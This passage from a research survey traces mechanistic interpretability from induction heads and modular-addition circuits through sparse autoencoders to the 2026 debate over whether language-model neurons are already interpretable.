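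The improvement came suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when the difference in error rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. It then stayed there, and its final value was about the same in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the curve of the model's overall error had a bump at that point. Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, never acquired much in-context learning.

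These changes could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In one experiment, they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares the current token with a list of numbers at each earlier position, called a key. They replaced the key k_j at position j with a mixture of it and the one before:

s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

The model learned the mixing proportion s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This let a single head match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. As expected, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than before.

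In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Most transformers also contain layers of ordinary neurons, and the researchers called the evidence suggestive for small models of that kind.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no removal experiments for its largest models. It does describe individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head by copying random sequences, and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched sentences that followed the same template, and directed about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for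 most in-context learning, but they cover only a few tasks. Nearly all the models were also trained on the same text in the same order, and a model's in-context learning score could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changed.

Later work reproduced the sudden change in a simpler setting. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted the tokens that were most common in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to predicting what usually followed the current token. The paper presents evidence that the simpler strategy of predicting common tokens delays the better one.

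### Choosing the right name

Olsson and colleagues studied one mechanism in many models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, published in late 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues instead tried to explain everything that one real language model, GPT-2 small, does to complete one kind of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

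The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Some attention heads detect at the second "John" that this name has appeared before. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, provide the same information by a different route. At the end of the sentence, another group of heads uses this information to turn the attention of the last group, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

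The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of the other heads with average values, which removed their information about the particular sentence. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one.

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model still did the task almost as well, because other heads that had contributed little took over. Someone who ran only this test might have wrongly concluded that the name movers didn't matter. Some heads in the circuit consistently made the right answer less likely. The researchers also searched for and found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

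The result was still remarkable for a model that nobody had built for the task. But a research team had to do a great deal of work to explain how the model handles a single kind of sentence, and the explanation doesn't carry over head for head to other networks. As the comparison of GPT-2 models in the first section showed, networks with the same architecture can rely on different numbers of heads for this kind of task.

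### Adding numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues came much closer to explaining a whole network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, published in early 2023. Their main example was a one-layer transformer trained to do addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 113 + 37.

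The network represents each number as an angle. The simplest version would put the numbers in order around a circle, 360/113 degrees apart. Adding two numbers would then mean adding their angles, and going past a full turn would have the same effect as subtracting 113. The trained network uses five such circles at once, each with a different multiple of 360/113 degrees between consecutive numbers. Nanda and colleagues call these multiples the network's key frequencies, and in their main example they were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

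On the circle with frequency 14, 100 is at 140.18° and 50 is at 70.09°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140.18° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 70.09° | 0.341 | 0.940 |

Two standard trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864

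sin(u + v) = sin u · cos v + cos u · sin v = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.27°, the position of 37 on this circle. The attention and neuron layers approximate these products.

The network then has to score all 113 possible answers. On each circle, a candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the combined angle. The score is 1 for an exact match and lower for anything else. But a single circle doesn't separate the candidates well. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 45 is only about three degrees from 37, so it scores 0.998. This is why the other circles matter:

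| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The table gives every circle equal weight, but the real network weights them somewhat differently. Only the correct answer gets the top score on all five.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The network's internal representations of the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, as the account implied. Most of the neurons closely followed a simple formula involving a single frequency. The formula for the scores accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the key frequencies made the network fail, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance, which suggests that the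 explanation left out mostly noise.

The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. The network was trained on only 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Thousands of passes through the data later, it fairly suddenly got the rest right too, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to measure, they could see that the circular method had been developing gradually long before scores on the other sums improved. The network had first memorised the training examples, then developed the general method while it still had the memorised answers. The scores jumped as those answers faded.

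This is unusually good evidence by the standards of the previous section. The researchers examined the weights as well as the behaviour, they could test every possible input, and their explanation predicted what would happen when they changed the network. But the network was tiny, and they could recognise the waves because its task had a known mathematical structure.

### More features than neurons

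Circuits are much easier to find when each feature has its own neuron, but the car detector in InceptionV1 had shown that features can share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used very small networks to investigate when this happens.

In a typical experiment, the network received a list of numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. It had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original. With x as the list, W as the table of weights and b as a list of constants, the reconstruction was

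x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wx is the compressed version, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers varied how much each feature counted toward the network's error and how sparse the features were, meaning how often each was zero.

When the network had to compress five features into two numbers, which features it kept depended on how often they were absent. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Other settings produced triangles and tetrahedra, and the networks tended to switch abruptly from one arrangement to another.

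An example with two features compressed into one number shows why sharing causes little error when features are sparse. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and reconstruct the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the reconstruction is perfect. It is also perfect if only the second is present, because h is then negative. The reconstruction is wrong when both are present, which is rare for sparse features. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3, and the network reconstructs 0.3 and 0.

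The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the same value for the second. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and its value is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average squared error is p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature, which gives:

| How often each feature is present | Error if they share | Error if only one is stored |
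|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Half the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| One time in 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| One time in 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Features that share neurons cause errors only when they occur together, and rare features seldom do. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the same intuition for why sparser features are more likely to be in superposition. Larger networks can benefit even more from superposition, because a layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

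Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition, at least for simple functions such as the absolute value. Researchers therefore could not assume that a network would separate its features before using them.

The toy models showed that superposition can happen and gave a reason to expect it. They couldn't show how much of it there is in a large language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare against. The experiments also used unlimited fresh data, so the networks couldn't memorise particular examples. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) pointed out this restriction and studied the case of limited data.

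The idea also suggested a remedy, looking for features in mixtures of neurons. Researchers later did this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

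### Limits that people recognised at the time

Researchers in the field acknowledged that these results fell far short of explaining the systems people were starting to use. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a sympathetic post from January 2021, listed three difficulties with the circuits programme.

One difficulty was scale. Researchers began the programme by collecting the images that most activated each neuron, which takes more work as the network and dataset grow. Later successes didn't remove this difficulty, since the most complete explanations were of the smallest networks. Finding features has since become easier at scale, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract them from models with billions of weights. Scale is still an obstacle to complete explanations, as ARC's 432-weight network shows.

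The post also pointed out that the method depends on modular structure. If every neuron responded equally to everything, or connected to the others at random, researchers could not pick out a circuit. InceptionV1 was modular enough for the method to work, but the post raised concerns about the many small weights that connect a circuit to the rest of the network, and about copies of the same ability elsewhere. It suggested deleting a circuit to see what the network could still do. The backup heads in GPT-2 small later showed that the concern about copies was justified. The method still depends on modular structure, although researchers can now find features that don't have their own neurons.

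The remaining difficulty was that people choose the labels. An output of an image classifier has a correct label, such as "dog", because an engineer assigned it. Nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron in the middle of the network, so researchers look at a limited number of examples and decide that "curve" is a good name. They can compare the neuron's responses with a person's labels, as Cammarata did, but that measures agreement with a human concept. This limit still holds. Even in the tiny logic network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, each circuit had hundreds of consistent labellings.

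The choice of behaviours also limited what these studies could show. Wang and colleagues picked a task with an obvious right answer, and Nanda and colleagues picked one with known mathematics. Such choices make sense when a method is new, but success on these tasks gives little evidence of how often the method would work on a behaviour chosen at random, or on one that nobody has noticed. Researchers have since automated parts of the search for circuits, but they still usually start from a behaviour they have chosen.

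Researchers had also found that an explanation can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from others, including the popular guided backpropagation, barely changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image, so they looked sensible even when the weights were random.

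The methods that failed this test are still unreliable for explaining what a network has learned, and the warning applies to newer methods too. Seven years later, Sutter and colleagues found that sufficiently flexible mappings could match an algorithm to a language model with random weights.

In 2022, Tilman Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies of the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and called the research "largely unproductive". They wanted researchers to compare methods on shared benchmarks and judge them by whether the methods help engineers diagnose and fix faults. Some researchers were already trying to edit individual facts stored in language models, but most interpretability papers did not test whether their methods were useful in practice.

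Olah and colleagues had argued for a different standard. They compared the field to a young natural science, where the aim is to make true and falsifiable claims about small parts of a network, and a method's usefulness is a separate matter. A correct account of a circuit, for example, should predict what happens when someone edits its weights. Work can meet one standard without meeting the other. Nanda and colleagues did very well by the scientific standard, but they studied addition modulo 113, a task that didn't need a better method. A method could also help engineers fix faults without giving them a correct account of the network. The complaint about weak standards still applies in 2026, when Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and cite recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

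### Too little, too late?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI risk, thought the main problem was time. In a September 2021 online conversation, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that when a dangerous AGI arrived, researchers would be able to show interesting patterns in some layer's attention, but not whether the system was planning to kill everyone. He meant this partly as praise, because he considered most AI safety work useless and Olah exceptional for working on something that could lead anywhere important.

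According to Hubinger, Olah was confident that people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. He thought the resulting explanation would be faithful to the model, unlike those from methods that only approximate what a network does in particular cases. By early 2023, the modular-addition network was the best evidence for this belief, and curve detectors showed that it could hold for part of a useful network.

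Both could be right, because Olah was talking about what is possible and Yudkowsky about what would be finished in time. One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the participant probably expected AGI to take longer and alignment to be easier than he did, and that he would value small steps just as much if there were decades to take them.

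His prediction about pace has held up so far. Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The work may still come in time, because partial knowledge might be enough to catch a dangerous model even if nobody can fully explain it.

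## How much of a current network can be explained?

In the early 2020s, the fullest explanations were of networks that did one small task. A commercial language model does thousands of things, so researchers trying to explain one first had to find parts that made sense on their own. From 2023, many of them looked for those parts with sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, a researcher who worked on *Zoom In* argued that sparse autoencoders had been unnecessary, because most of a network's own neurons already make sense.

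### Learning a dictionary

Let x be the list of activations in one layer of a network, for one token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x with a learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … , usually many more than the layer has neurons. It first computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in those proportions, plus a constant b:

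x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to reduce this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the rest is the sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the total strength of the entries in use, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

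Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1 and b = 0, some of the possible descriptions are:

| Description | Reconstruction error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of d₁ and 4 of d₂ | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 5 of d₃ | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4.95 of d₃ | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

The penalty favours the single entry d₃, a mixture of both neurons, over a separate entry for each neuron. It also makes the autoencoder slightly understate the strength and tend to leave out faint features. If the activations were (3, 4.02), the extra 0.02 might be a real trace of d₂, but including d₂ would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

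Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) did this for a one-layer model. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. One entry was activated by mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and by photographs of it. When the researchers fixed the entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the entry corresponds to something the model uses.

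### What the dictionaries get wrong

A dictionary can contain many such entries and still explain the network poorly. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a large sample of text.

The share of variation does not measure how much the missing part matters to the model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this more directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. Some of the missing part may never be explained. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying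 that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It might be harmless, since a larger dictionary may simply show finer detail, but it means that nobody can count a network's features by counting dictionary entries.

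Feature absorption is worse, because it makes labels misleading. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate entries would add 2 to the total strength, but one entry pointing halfway between the directions can represent both with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalizes total strength, so it favors building the first letter into the entry for *short*. The entry for "starts with S" then doesn't activate on that word, and someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't represented the word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports cases like this.

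Training the same autoencoder twice can also give two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in every dictionary, so any one dictionary depends partly on chance. This is another case of several explanations fitting the same network, and Barez and colleagues list it among the method's known failures, along with splitting, absorption, and dead and duplicate entries.

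### Dictionaries against simpler tools

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether the dictionaries work well in practice despite these faults. They wanted to use a model's activations to detect users' harmful requests, including unfamiliar ones such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

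A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that could use only one dictionary entry couldn't fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than the probe on the raw activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

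AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model to include a chosen concept in its answers. A second language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 2. Averaged across the Gemma models tested, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, while turning up a matching dictionary entry scored about 0.17.

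Both comparisons suit the simpler tools. A probe needs labelled examples and a prompt has to describe the concept in words, so people can use them only for concepts they have already thought of. A dictionary might reveal a concept nobody was looking for, which neither comparison measured. But many proposed safety uses start from a known concern, such as harmful requests, and the dictionaries helped little with those. Researchers have kept training them, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the results, hosts autoencoders for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

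### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), tried to show this for individual prompts. They use attribution graphs, diagrams in which points represent features and arrows show how much one feature contributes to another.

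Researchers call a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons MLP layers, to distinguish them from its attention layers. The method goes as follows:

1. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what the MLP layers will output from what goes into them, using a few features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
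2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. This replacement model is only an approximation. In one 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original about half the time.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as fixed error terms. They also fix where each attention head looks, copying this from the original model. The corrected version now gives exactly the original output.
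4. With those things fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, so the researchers can calculate every contribution. They remove the small ones and group similar features together.

Suppose a feature that makes the answer "Austin" more likely receives input from two other features. A Texas feature with strength 2 acts through a weight of 0.6 and contributes 1.2. A "name a capital" feature with strength 1.5 acts through a weight of 0.4 and contributes 0.6. The error terms add 0.2, so the total input is 2, and the Texas feature supplies 60% of it.

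This example simplifies a real case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded like that, although the graph also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

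The Anthropic researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in their papers were among these successes. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

Some of the gaps come from the method itself, which holds attention patterns fixed and so can't explain why heads attend where they do. In the story about Marta Quill, a graph could show an induction head copying "Quill" but not how the head locates the right place to copy from, which is the harder step. The error terms are also unexplained, and a graph is of little use when they account for much of the answer. Explaining a quarter of prompts therefore means explaining much less than a quarter of the model.

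### Back to the neurons

With both autoencoders and transcoders, researchers study the network through a second, learned model. They accepted this because analyzing neurons directly seemed hopeless. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do, and it traced circuits directly through the neurons.

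Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the curve images for Olah's team, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the 26,000-word essay an informal working hypothesis.

His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, for which Olah and colleagues had found no shared property. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of images and spending a few seconds considering what single thing it might show. He saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does a car photographed at an angle.

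The new description fits images that the old one didn't mention. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

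He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is weaker than his original claim that it is a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. If the neuron detects V shapes as such, a plain drawing of a V should activate it strongly, as drawn curves activated the curve detectors. If the V must also look like a cat or a car, "V shape" is only part of the neuron's description.

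Cammarata also rejects the other main example in *Zoom In*, the car feature that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons. He says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

To find out why he had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, he trained new versions of the network. They had the same size and training data, but included architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced for other reasons. In these versions, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where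 a larger network had several for particular kinds. If a lack of space makes networks pack unrelated things together, the neurons in the smaller versions should instead have been the hardest to interpret.

That is a better argument against superposition in image networks than the V shape, because the two explanations predict different things. It also fits the toy models of 2022. The features in their basic experiments were independent, so the networks had no sensible way to merge them into broader ones. Cars and trucks do have something in common, so a network could merge them. But the result depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and it may not carry over to language models, which he studied separately.

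### From 2% to 90%

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

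His other explanation for apparent mixtures is that the tools were bad. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often predicted "boat" as the next word. The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token. Another neuron mostly detected "pr" but also responded to strings of base64. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words.

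The essay and the press coverage include some striking figures:

| Network | Year of study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
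| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models like Qwen3, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that turns negative numbers into something close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The result a can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a times a fixed list of numbers w to the information that passes on to later layers. A positive activation adds w and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs have opposite effects and can have different meanings. Cammarata therefore judges them separately.

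The figures in the table aren't comparable, as thezvi points out, so they don't show a rise from 2% to 90%. The weights of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it, and most of the predictions were poor. The 2026 standard was whether a neuron has one main meaning. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one meaning for each sign counts as two successes.

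Chance is a minor worry by comparison. For a random sample of 500, the margin of error around 70% is about four percentage points.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

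Cammarata writes that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer. On that view, a mixed neuron is usually one that nobody has thought about for long enough. But with enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

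Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes, since these tend to bring in looser associations. The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact percentages are unimportant, but that it matters why things share a neuron. A researcher can study the network directly if they share it because they are related, but has to untangle the network first if the grouping is arbitrary.

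This has some merit, but an auditor needs more than a relationship that makes sense in hindsight. Few people who knew that a neuron detected "iy" would have guessed that it was related to "do it yourself". A fairer test is whether a neuron's description predicts its behavior on new text.

Cammarata had promised a technical paper, and on 10 November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, reported tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron.

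A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. Another test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron fires on each token. Replacing the neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

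These results answer part of Nanda's complaint, since a description that was merely ingenious would not predict new activations so well. The results are less impressive when the task is to find rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. Also, the good simulations were for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most in the model, but they also write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

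### Tests by other researchers

Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The argument that weak activations matter little rests on this experiment. If the result holds in general, researchers can ignore most of the network when explaining a prediction.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one needs if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, without experts, the share fell as the models grew. In the Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The number rose in the three other families too, by between 1.4 and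 6.1 times.

The Goodfire figure also looks less extreme once it includes the expert that Tigges and colleagues left untouched, which processes every token. With that expert counted, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8%. A different rule, which ranked all the neurons together, lowered this to 12%.

The post tests sparsity, so despite its title it does not show that the neurons are hard to read. All 286,000 neurons could have clear meanings and still be too many for a person to go through for one token. A further study by inneratom-ai is supposed to test the 90% figure itself, but as of late November 2026 nobody outside Goodfire had reported such a test.

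In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron contributes "John" to the output. An automated description based only on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

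Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This supports Cammarata's view that the parts are readable, though it also means that a model uses many parts to recall even a simple fact.

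Neurons have the same weakness as dictionaries when people already know what they are looking for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they beat searches for keywords or similar text. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

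All these tests used models whose weights anyone can download. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their architectures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to these models, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

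### Readable parts and the whole

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one clear meaning, Nanda's other objection still stands. As the Hindustan Times describes it, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they have the complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

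A neuron's effect on the output depends on which other neurons are active, and a list that gives each neuron a single meaning leaves that out. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion pairs of them. Most pairs will be uninteresting, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

The same problem appears in a simpler machine, the MOS 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording studied. Knowing that each transistor is a switch does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction. An explanation must also describe what groups of transistors do together.

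This may be why experts gave such different estimates after the essay appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a label for a neuron is a very small part of an explanation of the model. Neither number is a precise measurement. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on AxBench, was harsher, calling the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

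Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each solved piece narrows down the pieces around it. He also thinks larger models help, because their neurons have narrower meanings. If so, it might be easier to explain a whole network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that nobody has named yet. The strongest version of this view is that such work is most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative.

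Researchers can now describe a great many individual parts of a large model fairly accurately, and they can partly trace how some of those parts produce a particular answer. They have not yet combined these findings into an explanation of any large language model that is nearly as complete as the one for small networks trained on modular addition.

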